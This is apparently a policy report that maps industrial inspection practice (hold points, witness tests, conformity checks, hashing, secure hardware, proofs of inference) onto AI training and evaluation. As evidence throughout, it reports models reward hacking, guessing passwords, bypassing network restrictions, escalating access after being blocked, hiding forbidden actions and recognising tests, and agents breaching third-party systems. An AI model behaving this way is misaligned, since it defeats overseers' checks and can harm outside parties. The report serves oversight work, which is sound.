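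The training configuration shows how easily the developer could extend the run. Reflection gradually lowered Beam's learning rate to almost zero at the planned end, so it had to choose that end in advance. With a constant rate, as in K2-Horizon's larger models, the developer can continue training for as long as it likes.

The limit should also cover all training, not just pretraining. The largest K2-Horizon model went through 15.1 trillion tokens of pretraining and then another 1.9 trillion of mid-training with the same objective. If the limit applied only to pretraining, a developer could get around it by labeling the excess as mid-training.

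There is no reason to delay a decision to end the run, but the inspector should record a hash of the finished base model, because many later models may be built from it. Hastings-Woodhouse would require another safety case and vote before any further training. That seems stricter than necessary if the next stage only trains the model on written examples, since the base model will still be available for testing. A hold is much easier to justify if the next stage lets the model run programs or use the internet.

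### Gains made after pretraining

Inspections tied to pretraining made most sense when a bigger pretraining run was the main route to a better model. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, argues that rules built on that assumption fail when progress comes from other sources. Computation thresholds then no longer identify the most capable models, regulators can't predict a model's abilities from the size of its pretraining run, and more companies may be able to compete. Belfield accepts that the case for the four phases would be much weaker if more computation stopped driving progress.

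There is strong evidence that the source of improvement has shifted from pretraining to later training. The trade newsletter SemiAnalysis reports that OpenAI built its o1, o3 and GPT-5 models on the same base model, GPT-4o, and that for 18 months its gains came from later training alone. An inspector who attended only pretraining would have missed all the training that produced those gains.

In a more recent example, Beam's main reinforcement-learning run took about four weeks on 10,500 chips. That is about 294,000 chip-days, compared with 135,000 for pretraining. The difference in computation is smaller, because chips do less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning. The research group Epoch AI assumes that chips run at 5 to 20 percent of their top speed in reinforcement learning and 15 to 35 percent in pretraining. Beam's pretraining reached 21 percent. If Epoch AI's range for reinforcement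 learning applies to Beam, its reinforcement learning used between half and twice as much computation as its pretraining.

Other developers, including the institute that made K2-Horizon, still spend most of their computation on pretraining. SemiAnalysis says OpenAI has since fixed its problems with pretraining and can again use it to improve its models. Epoch AI cautions that there is little data on how reinforcement learning scales.

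One response, used in the forum proposal, is to count all the computation behind a model, including the training of the base model and of any models that generated training data. This closes a loophole in the threshold but doesn't provide enough inspection points. If the doubling schedule continued after Beam's pretraining, the next test would come when later training had used as much computation as pretraining did. On the estimate above, that would happen at most once in four weeks of reinforcement learning, and perhaps not at all. Yet Reflection found that Beam's abilities kept improving throughout its reinforcement learning, with no sign of levelling off. Tests in that stage should be scheduled by elapsed time or by changes in the model's scores.

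Pretraining is still a practical stage to inspect. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) calls pretraining compute a "highly imperfect proxy" for risk but focuses on it anyway, partly because large runs are easier to monitor. Inspecting these runs also establishes which base models exist and who holds them, which inspectors will need to know at later stages.

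An inspection schedule for training cannot cover the computation used when people run the model. A model may solve harder problems with more time to work on them, even though its weights stay the same. Inspectors can allow for this by testing each checkpoint with a large amount of computation per question, but a user with more money may later exceed that amount.

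## Inspection points in safety fine-tuning

Training after pretraining shapes much of a model's behavior, and an inspector could divide the safety part of it into six steps. The steps come from Ai2's account of Olmo 3 and from system cards, the reports on abilities and safety that developers publish with new models. No developer has published an inspection plan for these steps, so the last column is again inferred from industrial practice.

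| Step | Record that the developer followed the agreed procedure | Point that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Write the statement of intended behaviour | Dated text, its hash, and the changes since the last version | Review point |
| Fix the training examples | Hashes of the files, the origin of each set, and the code that selects what the model learns from | Witness point |
| Fix the graders and reward settings | Grader code and instructions, list of environments, results of trial attempts | Hold point |
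| Run the training | Log of settings and checkpoints, sampled transcripts, reports from monitors | Surveillance |
| Choose or merge candidates | Scores of all candidates, a selection rule written beforehand, merging proportions | Witness point |
| Confirm that earlier safety results still hold | Scores of the exact version to be used, beside those of the last released version | Hold point |

*Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) offers something similar for AI systems in general: a matrix of who is responsible for what at each stage, with interview questions and a rubric of good practice. Kim and colleagues tried it on a tool that tags business documents and another that allocates housing help. They do not try to show that a good process causes a good result, and the records in the table don't show this either.

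### The statement and the examples

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 describes fine-tuning towards the values in Claude's constitution, a published document. OpenAI's equivalent is its Model Spec. An inspector can't check a model against such general text until someone has made it specific. According to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI turned the Model Spec's principles into specific rules for users under 18, trained the model on them, and tested the result in six categories, including self-harm and eating disorders. An inspector could trace each rule from the Model Spec to its test.

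A government might want to make the statement of intended behaviour a hold point, as SA Water does with a contractor's inspection plan. It could then dictate what the model says about politics by refusing to release the statement. At a review point, the inspector can confirm that the developer finalised the statement before training and that it covers whatever the law requires, without having to approve the rest.

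The training examples are easier to inspect. If 1 percent of a large set were faulty, an inspector who read 300 at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one faulty example. If only 0.1 percent were faulty, the chance would be 26 percent, so the inspector would also want an AI reviewer to read the whole set.

An inspector can read all the files and still miss a fault in how the training code uses them. According to the investment site Webull, a bug in the training data for Claude Mythos 5 caused the model to learn some undesirable behaviours that it should only have learned to flag. Anthropic caught the bug during training. The examples may have looked reasonable, since a model has to see bad behaviour to learn to recognise it. The inspector should therefore also check the code that marks which parts of each example the model should imitate.

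A witness point is enough for the examples, because the developer can usually repeat a bad fine-tuning run in days. The developer deposits hashes of the examples, gives notice and starts the run, and the inspector reads the examples while the run proceeds.

The inspector needs to confirm beforehand that the developer is keeping records. Some later training material comes from contractors who chat with models and rate the answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that a setting meant for internal use disabled safety filters on these chats from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting also disabled logging, so flagged conversations never reached a reviewer, and a review point for those months would have had no records to examine.

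### Graders and environments

During reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks in environments, such as simulated computers. Programs or models called graders score the attempts. A flaw in an environment or a grader can cause training to reward behaviour the developer did not want.

Some of the training environments for Mythos 5.1 had a login screen but gave the model no password. Guessing common passwords earned reward, so training encouraged it. Anthropic then built test environments without this flaw, and the model tried to guess the password in every attempt, as did all the other Claude models tested. Anthropic also audited every computer-use environment in the training mix and found that about half rewarded cheating or made it possible.

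Developers can also mistakenly give a grader the model's written reasoning, which monitors read for signs of bad intent. If the reasoning affects the score, the model may learn to write what scores well, and the monitors lose a source of evidence. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* describes a technical error that exposed about 8 percent of Claude Mythos Preview's reasoning to the reward function during training. The error went unnoticed for a long time and also affected two earlier models. For the later Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Webull reports Anthropic's estimate that reasoning was exposed in at least 2.7 percent of training episodes.

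An inspector could test for this error before the run starts by sending each grader pairs of attempts with the same answer but different reasoning. The scores within each pair should match, apart from the grader's normal variation. Because the error affected only part of the training, the inspector would need pairs from every environment.

Reward settings deserve the same attention. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* reports an attempt to reproduce earlier research with openly available models. Models that learned to cheat their graders also misbehaved badly on some other tests, though not consistently. Adding a penalty that keeps the model close to its starting version changed what a monitor could learn, because the models still cheated but their written reasoning was about genuinely solving the problem.

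Graders and environments need a hold point, unlike written examples, because the model acts during reinforcement learning. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that the model occasionally bypassed network restrictions in training and downloaded data from the internet that let it shortcut the task. Anthropic saw no other use of this access, but a model with worse tendencies could have done harm before anyone read the transcript.

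Both companies have since paused training for reasons of this kind. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the company paused some training for two weeks after AI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised a third party's systems. It held a large reinforcement-learning run for longer, restarting it on 28 August after new safety and security requirements for the training environment were in place. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says that the company paused higher-risk environments for several weeks on models it had not yet released. Most of the training has resumed, but some environments remain paused until someone reviews them manually. Each company released its own hold, as the owner of a nuclear plant does under Appendix B.

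### The case for attending the run

Anthropic found the password problem by reviewing the run. It had checked the environments for such flaws before using them, but with older, less capable models that missed some of the tricks, and it had not rechecked old environments after improving its methods. An outside inspector who looked only at the inputs would probably have approved the environments too.

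So somebody has to examine what happens during the run. But the people who found the flaw read transcripts of the model's attempts, which an inspector can do from anywhere. A person reading unaided would also miss most of what matters. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic sampled several hundred thousand transcripts, had another model summarise and rate them, and gave researchers the results. The table uses the rates Anthropic found to compare an inspector who reads 300 randomly chosen transcripts with software that reads 300,000.

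| Behaviour in training | Share of episodes | Chance that 300 transcripts include a case | Expected cases in 300,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaining extra access after being blocked | 0.2% | 45% | 600 |
| Trying to get round network restrictions | 0.05% | 14% | 150 |
| Succeeding | 0.01% | 3% | 30 |

A visiting inspector would also struggle to tell which misbehaviour matters. In environments that Mythos 5.1 shared with other recent Claude models, Anthropic's classifier flagged attempts to obtain answers from outside the task in 20 to 28 percent of episodes, depending on the model. Far fewer attempts succeeded. In a large family of coding environments, Mythos 5.1 earned a reward by cheating in about 0.06 percent of episodes. The inspector therefore needs the grader's scores as well as the transcripts.

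The run therefore suits surveillance, in which software reads a large sample and the inspector chooses what it looks for. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) likewise treats evaluating environments and monitoring training data as separate parts of the company's oversight. Surveillance also needs a way to stop work. Anthropic noticed the password problem relatively early in the run and removed the affected environments from later runs. An inspector with Transport for NSW's power to add a hold point could also have demanded a decision about the rest of that run.

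Developers can also improve the check on inputs. Manufacturers often inspect the first article from a new production line before making the rest, and a developer could do something similar with an environment. Before training, the developer would have the model attempt each task a few hundred times with its weights frozen, and reviewers would look for tricks that earn a reward. A bad environment would then leave no training to undo. The developer would have to repeat these trials as the model improved. Anthropic has found that weaker models can find more of the tricks that later models discover if they are given much more computing time and suitable prompts and tools.

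Checking the inputs is a better use of an inspector's time than watching the run, because a fault in a grader affects every attempt it scores, while a transcript shows only one attempt. The password case is a good reason to keep surveillance in the plan, but the remedy was still to correct the environments.

### Choosing a candidate

A developer usually finishes with several usable versions of the model and may blend some of them, as Ai2 did for Olmo 3. A blend is a new set of weights, so the originals' test results don't automatically apply to it.

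Choosing among candidates can make a model look safer than it is, even if everyone is honest. Suppose ten candidates each misbehave in 5 percent of situations, and the developer tests each one in 200 situations. The measured rates will differ by chance, and the lowest will average just under 3 percent. If the developer publishes that figure, readers will think the developer picked an unusually safe model, when all ten were equally safe.

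When a developer picks a winner from several candidates, the inspector can correct for the selection by running new tests on the winner. The record should also include the losing candidates, because one good result in ten attempts means something different from one good result in a single attempt, and the inspector can't tell which happened from the winner's scores alone. The selection rule should be dated before the test results, or the developer could write it to fit the candidate it already preferred.

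The choice of version works as a witness point because picking a file harms nobody and the developer can easily reverse the decision the next day. The hold point should come just afterwards, before anyone uses the chosen version for real work.

### Confirming the earlier results

At this last stage, the developer repeats the earlier safety tests on the exact version it plans to use. OpenAI, for example, checks that each new model withstands the jailbreaks that testers found before. Jailbreaks are prompts that get a model to do what it was trained to refuse.

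The plan needs to define a baseline for "still hold". Anthropic found Mythos 5.1 slightly worse than Claude Opus 5 on its overall measure of misaligned behaviour but better than Mythos 5, so the model would pass or fail depending on which predecessor the plan named. The plan also needs a margin for chance variation, because Anthropic's automated audit scores several dozen kinds of behaviour. If 40 independent measures each had a 5 percent chance of a false alarm, an unchanged model would fail at least one of them 87 percent of the time.

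The developer must keep both the old version and the old test settings. OpenAI warns that its comparison figures for earlier models may come from versions of those models newer than the ones it launched. Anthropic's card corrects a mistake by an outside tester, whose runs labelled "without thinking" in previous cards had let the model reason first.

A hold at this stage can be short. Before letting the first usable version of Mythos Preview work as an agent on internal systems, Anthropic restricted it to a small group for 24 hours. Staff from its alignment, interpretability and security teams ran about a dozen sets of tests, and research leaders reviewed a single recommendation before lifting the restriction.

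The tests found no evidence of coherent harmful goals, but Anthropic says they missed the most worrying behaviour, which emerged only in monitored use afterwards. In rare cases, early versions of the model took actions they seemed to recognise as forbidden and then tried to hide them. Anthropic's testing tools did not imitate long working sessions well, and the behaviour was too rare to show up in a small sample. Restricting access to a few people had also limited the variety of tasks the model was given.

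A longer hold would have solved only part of this, because some faults appear only in real work. A staged release is better suited to catching them. OpenAI restricted the use of its Astra models for a period after their blocking evaluation, before making them widely available to staff as coding agents. Inspectors would call this a conditional release, and the plan should specify what would end it.

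### When a release lapses

Anthropic adjusted the training of Mythos Preview several times after that first review, so staff later used versions that the 24-hour tests had not covered. Further training can weaken earlier safety training, even when the new material is unrelated to safety and nobody intends the change. It can also strengthen it, as Olmo 3's rising safety score showed. An inspector can't assume either result, so a release given after supervised fine-tuning is poor evidence about the model after reinforcement learning.

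A release should therefore identify one set of weights by its hash and lapse when the weights change. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a broader version of this rule for outside audits of AI companies. Every finding would list its assumptions and expire automatically when an important one no longer holds, because a correct conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks.

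Applied strictly, the rule would cover harmless changes. Developers often round a model's weights so that it runs on less memory, which changes the hash but usually leaves behaviour very similar. The release should lapse here too, but a short repeat of the safety tests could restore it. New reinforcement learning would call for the full set of tests and a new hold on any new environments.

The release also has to name the safeguards and fallback models. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, so a hash can't distinguish the one with stricter safeguards from the other. When a safety filter triggers, Fable 5.1 passes the request to an older model. In one test of coding agents against malicious instructions hidden in their material, Anthropic found that this older model, Claude Opus 4.8, had handled 95 percent of the requests, including every request where an attack succeeded. Replacing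 Opus 4.8 could therefore change Fable 5.1's result without changing its weights.

Inspection points, including the rule that work stops when a release lapses, bind only those who are subject to the plan. Once a developer has published a model's weights, anyone can train them further.

### Models without distinct versions

All six steps assume that a developer finishes a model before starting to use it. Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, argue that this assumption fails inside AI companies. A model sold to customers needs stable versions, but staff can keep fine-tuning an internal model on company data, connect it to other systems and copy it into variants that develop separately. In their example, a model passes an assessment in January, then is fine-tuned daily and gains new tools during February. By March its abilities may have changed substantially,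 although no single change looked important. An experimental model can also gradually become an everyday tool without any moment that counts as deployment.

Manufacturers have ways to control continuous production, though they didn't design them for software that learns. A steel mill can cast metal around the clock, and some drug factories run an unbroken flow from powder to tablet. They divide the output into batches by quantity or time, and each batch gets its own number, test results and release. Under change control, staff propose any process change in writing, someone with authority decides how much retesting it needs, and nobody uses the new process until then.

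The concept of a batch applies well to AI models. However often a developer updates a model, it can save and hash the weights of each version in use, and copies of a file are more alike than two samples from one melt of steel. Developers can also manage parallel branches by recording the parent of each one, much as a tank shop records which plate each cut piece came from. Each branch would inherit its parent's records but would need its own release.

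Most branches are experiments that nobody relies on, so holding all of them would waste time. The hold can apply when someone gives a branch access to company systems or uses it to train a model meant for release. This also deals with much of the drift from experiment to everyday use. The model may have no clear deployment date, but somebody has to grant it each new permission, and software can log the grant and block it until the hold is released.

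Change control is harder to transfer. Suppose a plan requires full retesting after any update of more than 10 million tokens. A developer that adds 2 million every working day never exceeds the limit in a single update, yet adds 40 million in four weeks. Counting all tokens added since the last released version solves this, because the total passes the limit on the sixth day. But Kutasov and colleagues needed only 3 million tokens of advice conversations to improve a model's behaviour greatly, and a bad dataset of the same size might do comparable damage. Every version that goes into use should therefore get a short automatic test, and the limit should be used only to determine when full retesting is due.

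Kwon and Casper object that existing rules largely let the developer decide which changes matter, so it can describe each step as minor. A plan could instead list the changes that need a new release, such as new reinforcement learning, new tools or weaker monitoring, and require the inspector's agreement to alter the list. Several of their suggestions resemble change control, including auditable logs of every modification and reviews triggered by a new ability or use. Such a list would still be less reliable than a welding code's essential variables, since researchers are only beginning to learn which details of training affect safety.

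Batch numbers and change records have the same gap as training logs, because they cover only the branches that a developer declares. In August 2026, Anthropic revealed in its own risk report that it had an unreleased model more capable than Mythos 5 (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic details unreleased Model 2, new alignment concerns*, 2026).

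## Pre-deployment evaluation as an acceptance test

Pre-deployment evaluation has a similar purpose to a factory acceptance test. The buyer of a tank agrees on the tests in advance and can send someone to watch them, whereas an AI developer often chooses its own tests, runs them alone and publishes a summary. The table compares the steps of a tank's pressure test with what an inspector of a model could do.

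| Step | Pressure test of the air tank | Evaluation of a model |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the item | Compare the tank with its serial number and drawings | Compare the weights, filters and tools with the developer's description |
| Check the set-up | Check that the gauge is accurate and no air is trapped inside | Check the model's starting access, time limit and safeguards |
| Run the agreed test before a witness | Raise the water pressure, typically to 1.3 times the maximum working pressure | Run the agreed number of attempts, some on tasks the developer has not seen |
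| Record deviations | Note a leak from a temporary fitting | Note crashed runs and set-up errors |
| Compare with the criteria | No leak or distortion in the tank itself | Success rate below the agreed limit |
| Release or retest | Sign the report, or repair the tank and repeat | Release the model, or change it and repeat |

If the first step goes wrong, the later steps are useless, because even a careful test of the wrong tank provides no evidence about the intended one.

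### Conformity checks in aviation

Under section 21.33 of the US federal aviation regulations, a company seeking approval for a design must show that the materials, parts and assembly of an aircraft, engine or part match that design before presenting it to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for testing. The company may not then change the article before the test unless the FAA agrees.

The FAA calls its own check a conformity inspection. The company signs a statement that the article matches the drawings, except for any differences it lists. An FAA inspector, or an authorised deputy who may work for the manufacturer, then compares the article with the drawings and can also compare the test rig with the test plan. Engineers decide whether each difference matters. Different paint on a bracket probably doesn't matter for a strength test but could invalidate a fire test.

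AI developers could adopt the rule against late changes almost as it stands. They often modify a model after giving it to outside testers and before releasing it to customers, according to Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*.

A conformity inspection is only useful if the description it checks against is up to date. While developing the 737 MAX, Boeing raised the limit on how far flight-control software could move the aircraft's tail at one time from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees. The Seattle Times reported in 2019 that the safety analysis Boeing had sent to the FAA still gave the lower figure. The software repeatedly pushed the nose down on two flights that crashed, killing 346 people. An AI developer that adds a tool or loosens a filter late in development could leave its application out of date in the same way.

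### The reactor at Vogtle

New US nuclear reactors face a hold point whose acceptance criteria can be a decade old when they are applied. The licence lists inspections, tests, analyses and acceptance criteria. Each entry gives a design commitment, the check that will confirm it and the required result. Under 10 CFR 52.103(g), the company may not load fuel or otherwise operate the reactor until the NRC finds that the plant meets the criteria.

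The NRC licensed Vogtle 3, in Georgia, in February 2012 and made its finding on 3 August 2022. By then the operator, Southern Nuclear, had reported completing all 398 entries. NRC inspectors had examined a selection of them directly and reviewed the company's notices for the others. Southern Nuclear loaded the fuel in October 2022, and the reactor entered commercial operation in July 2023.

Because the criteria were fixed in the licence, Southern Nuclear could not relax an awkward one without asking the NRC to amend the licence, and the NRC could not quietly add a new one when the plant was nearly finished. But some criteria are weaker than they seem. For pressure tests on certain components, the criterion is that "a report exists and concludes" that the results conform to the ASME Code. That check depends on the report's author being reliable, so the NRC still needed inspectors at the site.

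Reactor criteria written in 2012 still made sense in 2022 because the design had changed little, but a list of dangerous abilities for AI models might need revision within months. The inspector and the developer could still finalize the list before each evaluation and record the reason for any later change.

### A set-up error in a cybersecurity test

In December 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published a result that shows why the set-up needs its own check. AISI had built a simulated company network called Zero Energy. According to *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026), it wanted to test whether models could find and exploit a way into a network whose design had passed a security review and that had no deliberately planted weakness.

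Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a network on all 12 attempts. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing. The model's cyber safeguards were off, no security team was defending the network, and a set-up error had given the model extra access.

How much the error matters depends on the decision. If a government would hold back any model that broke into Zero Energy, the head start could have turned a pass into a failure, and OpenAI could fairly ask for a retest. If a model failed to break in despite the extra access, the error would make that result more reassuring. GPT-5.6 Sol, the older model that AISI used for comparison, failed every time. If it had the same head start, the extra access was not enough by itself, and the newer models succeeded because they were more capable. Whether the newer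 models could have broken in from the intended starting point remains uncertain. Nobody had planted a route, so AISI had none to check against.

An inspector could have caught the error by comparing the model's accounts and permissions with the test plan before the first run. But here the outside tester, acting as the inspector, had built the range. The developer or a second tester therefore needs the right to check the inspector's work, just as a manufacturer can read the same pressure gauge as the buyer's inspector.

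The record should also include runs that went wrong. GPT-6 Astra completed 11 runs before an unrelated infrastructure problem stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range* (2026) reports that both models solved the range in every completed run. Leaving out the stopped run is reasonable if the model had nothing to do with the fault. But a tester who decides this after seeing the results could discard inconvenient runs, so the test plan should state beforehand which faults void a run.

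The set-up can also make the test itself dangerous. Workshops prefer to test tanks with water because compressed air stores far more energy, and a tank that burst under air pressure could kill the people watching. In cyber tests, AISI has given models internet access so that they work under the same conditions as a capable human attacker. AISI says this access was one of two features of the set-up that were central to an incident during a comparison of seven models over 122 runs. OpenAI's agents also compromised a third party's systems during a cybersecurity test. An inspector should therefore approve the isolation and network settings before such a test starts.

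### Reasons to send a witness

Scher and Thiergart set three conditions for an evaluation that one country could accept from another:

1. The tester has the right model, meaning the one the developer trained or deployed.
2. The process is secure, so that the developer's weights and the tester's questions both stay secret.
3. The test is effective at measuring the property that matters.

They give self-reported results very little weight. They suggest that inspectors observe the evaluations alongside the developer's researchers until secure hardware is ready. The difficulty is giving inspectors enough access to be sure of the model without letting them steal it.

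A witness improves on a written report mainly by detecting selective reporting. Suppose a model has a one-in-five chance of passing a safety test on any attempt. If the developer runs the test five times, it has a 67 percent chance of at least one pass and can truthfully report that run alone, but a witness would know about the other four. The witness can also bring questions the developer hasn't seen, ask for an unplanned repeat, and note which problems staff corrected during the test.

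A witness looking at a screen can't tell which weights produced the text, so attendance does little to verify the first condition. As in training, a complete log and a remote connection could replace much of what attendance otherwise provides.

Outside testers also need time. *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, says the institute often has only a short window of pre-deployment access to learn as much as it can. AISI published the Zero Energy results when customers could already use GPT-6.2 Astra. A test can serve as a hold point only if the notice period is long enough to run it and the developer waits for the result.

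### Criteria fixed before the test

*Certified Safe*, Salvador's design for an approval process based on aviation, would set the criteria during training. The regulator lists the requirements for legal deployment, and the developer plans an experiment for each. After training, the developer runs the experiments and the regulator checks the results against the list. This prevents a developer from choosing a standard that its finished model happens to meet.

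The list can still omit the most important property. In 1937 a US drug company's laboratory tested a liquid medicine for flavour, appearance and fragrance, but not for toxicity, and cleared it. The medicine contained diethylene glycol, which is used as antifreeze, and killed more than 100 people.

Criteria for AI models also need to specify the number of attempts. Suppose the limit is that a model with its safeguards on may succeed at a harmful task in no more than 1 percent of attempts. A run of failures is weaker evidence that the model meets this limit than it appears to be. The right-hand column gives the highest success rate that a tester could not rule out with 95 percent confidence.

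| Attempts, all of them failures | True success rate could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 12 | 22% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 299 | 1% |

Twelve runs were enough to show that GPT-6.2 Astra could break into Zero Energy, but if all twelve had failed, they would have been weak evidence that a model could not. At $50 each, the price of GPT-6.2 Astra's quickest run, 299 runs would cost about $15,000, which a large developer or a government could afford. The calculation also assumes that the attempts resemble what real users will try, which is much harder to arrange.

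Scher and Thiergart see the first two conditions mostly as narrow engineering problems and the third as a long scientific project. A tester may lack the skill or access to bring out a model's full ability, and some risks appear only when a model interacts with the outside world. Models can also recognise tests and may behave differently in them. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro, long since overtaken by newer models, scored 0.83 at telling tests from real use, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

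When a model fails, the rules for a retest matter as much as the original criterion. If the tester repeats the same questions, the developer can train the model on them and pass without fixing the wider fault. A retest should use new questions of the same kind. If the developer has changed the weights, it should also repeat the tests the model passed.

Finally, the criteria need a default rule for when the regulator misses its deadline. After the poisonings of 1937, Congress gave the US Food and Drug Administration 60 days to refuse a new drug, and the company could sell it if the agency did not act. In 1962, after the drug thalidomide had caused birth defects, mostly abroad, Congress turned this waiting period into a hold point by requiring the agency's approval before sale.

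### The wrong Llama

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, a model whose weights anyone could download. Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena, a website where visitors compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. That score ranked the model second.

The version that Meta submitted to LMArena was an experimental one, different from the model people could download. Meta had tuned it for conversation, and had said so in small print. The experimental version tended to give long, chatty answers with many emoji, which visitors seemed to like. When LMArena added the public version, it ranked 32nd. LMArena changed its rules and said that Meta should have made it clearer that the model was customised.

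The votes were genuine, and nobody had tampered with the website. A witness could have watched every comparison without noticing anything wrong, because the mistake was made before the test. Meta's disclosure didn't help, because most people read only the ranking, not the footnote. In an acceptance test, an inspector would have had to compare the two versions before the score counted.

Llama 4 was a relatively harmless case because the mismatch resulted in an inflated ranking. The same mismatch could be dangerous if a developer submitted an unusually cautious version for a test of weapons knowledge and then released a different one.

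### A fingerprint of the weights

The simplest way to compare two versions of a model is to compare their hashes, which are short codes computed from their files. Developers can also use hashes to commit themselves to training records. SHA-256, a common hashing method, turns any file into a code of 64 characters. The table shows the first eight for an imaginary model with a single weight, stored in a file as one character.

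| Weight in the file | Start of the SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| 1 | 6b86b273 |
| 2 | d4735e3a |

A model's hash is a short code computed from its weights, and changing even one weight slightly produces a completely different code. Llama 4 Maverick has about 400 billion weights, but its hash would be as short as a small model's. If the tester records the hash of the model tested and the developer publishes the hash of the model released, anyone with the released file can compute its hash and check for a match.

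The hash covers only the file, though, and a model's behaviour in use depends on other things too.

| Change after the test | Hash of the weights | Possible effect |
|---|---|---|
| New system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model) | Same | The model answers requests that it refused in the test |
| Weaker filters | Same | Harmful answers reach the user |
| New tools, such as a web browser | Same | The model can carry out plans it could only describe before |
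| Compression of the weights to save memory | Different | Usually slight, but the hash can't show how slight |

The inspector should therefore also record hashes of the system prompt, the filters, the serving software and the list of tools. These hashes can't cover everything, because a web browser lets the model read pages that change every day.

A strict rule against changes could also do harm. Developers may need to update a filter within hours when somebody discovers a way around it. The plan could allow changes that only block more requests, provided the developer records them for later review, and require a new release for any change that lets more through. Some updates will do both, and the developer and the inspector may disagree about how to classify them.

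Scher and Thiergart suggest keeping a tamper-resistant record of each version of the weights, which could show that the released model differs from the tested one by only a few modifications. This would help a developer that has fixed a minor fault, although the inspector would still need to repeat some tests.

### Secure hardware

An inspector who has the model's weights file can easily check its hash. But most commercial developers keep their weights on their own servers, so the inspector sees only the model's answers and would have to trust the hash the developer reports.

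Secure hardware could remove some of that dependence. A trusted execution environment is a protected part of a chip that runs only approved code and hides the data from the machine's owner. During an evaluation, the chip would compute a hash of the weights and software and sign it with a built-in secret key. It would do the same when the model is in use, and the inspector would compare the two hashes. The tester's questions and the developer's weights could stay hidden, which would also help with the second condition.

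However, the developer owns the building and has plenty of time alone with the machines. noze's *Cryptographic proofs over inference* points out that Nvidia's own document on the protected mode of its H100 chips excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from what the mode covers. In 2024, Scher and Thiergart judged that the method was nearly solved in principle but needed another one to four years of work. They also doubted that existing chips could withstand an attack by a well-funded state.

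This may be good enough for a company supervised by its own government. Opening a chip to forge a signature is a serious step for a firm that could lose its licence to operate, and several employees would probably have to know about it. Between rival states, the incentive to cheat is greater and a whistleblower is in more danger.

The same hardware could enforce a hold as well as check one. noze describes a sketch that Anthropic published with the security company Pattern Labs in June 2025. A security chip measures each stage of a machine's startup, and a separate server sends the decryption keys only if the measurements match the approved ones. If an inspector controlled that server, a model without a release could not run on those machines. The developer could still run it elsewhere if it had an unencrypted copy.

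### Proofs of inference

A newer method uses zero-knowledge proofs to try to avoid trusting the chip at all. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) explains that a zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For inference, the statement is that a particular model produced a particular answer.

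In November 2026 Anthropic released FlashProve, a prototype that does this for large language models. The developer first publishes a commitment, which works like a hash and binds the developer to one set of weights. It can then attach a proof to each answer (Anthropic, *Progress on provable inference for large language models*, 2026). The checker needs the commitment and the proof, but not the weights. Anthropic suggests that such proofs could help verify compliance with rules on the pace of AI development.

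The prototype ran on Llama 4 Maverick, the model from the leaderboard episode. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) gives the main figures.

| Item | Figure |
|---|---|
| Preparing the commitment | About 39 minutes, good for roughly 16 million requests |
| Speed of proving | About 110 tokens a second on one H100 |
| Proof for a request of 1,024 tokens | 18.78 MB |
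| Checking that proof | About 17 seconds |
| Cost compared with ordinary use | About 72 times as much per GPU, and 94 times under the heaviest load |

At those rates, proving an evaluation of 1,000 requests of 1,024 tokens each would take about 2.6 hours on one H100. At $2 an hour, that is roughly $5, which is cheap for an acceptance test. The proofs would fill 19 gigabytes, and checking them one after another would take just under five hours. Proofs would cost more for tasks in which a model works for hours, and for models larger than Llama 4 Maverick.

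A developer could prove a random sample of its answers to customers, since proving all of them would be far too expensive. With a 72-fold overhead, proving one request in 10,000 would add about 0.7 percent to the computing bill. The inspector must reveal which requests it has chosen only after the developer has answered them, or the developer could use the approved model only for those. The system would therefore have to let the developer prove an answer after sending it.

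FlashProve is still a prototype. Anthropic used the proof assistant Lean to prove that the protocol is sound, but Pogorelec reports that the company does not promise that the paper, the Lean version and the working code all match, so somebody has to check that by hand. A FlashProve proof identifies the model behind an answer, but it can't show that a filter was on or that the developer wasn't running a second model elsewhere.

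A government tester that already has the weights could use a simpler method. *TopLoc* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) takes a compact fingerprint of the numbers inside the model as it produces an answer. The tester then runs the same text through its own copy and checks the result against the fingerprint. In the paper's experiments, the method detected every unauthorised change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms. Because it detects changes in precision, it would also reveal some of the compression that a hash of the original file can't show. However, the tester needs a copy of the weights, which the developer may not want to hand over.

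### Before public release or before internal use

An acceptance test of a tank naturally comes just before delivery. By analogy, a government might put the hold point just before a model's public release. By then the developer has finished the filters and chosen the tools, so the inspector can test what customers will receive. A public launch is also easy to see, so a developer would find it hard to launch secretly without the inspector's approval.

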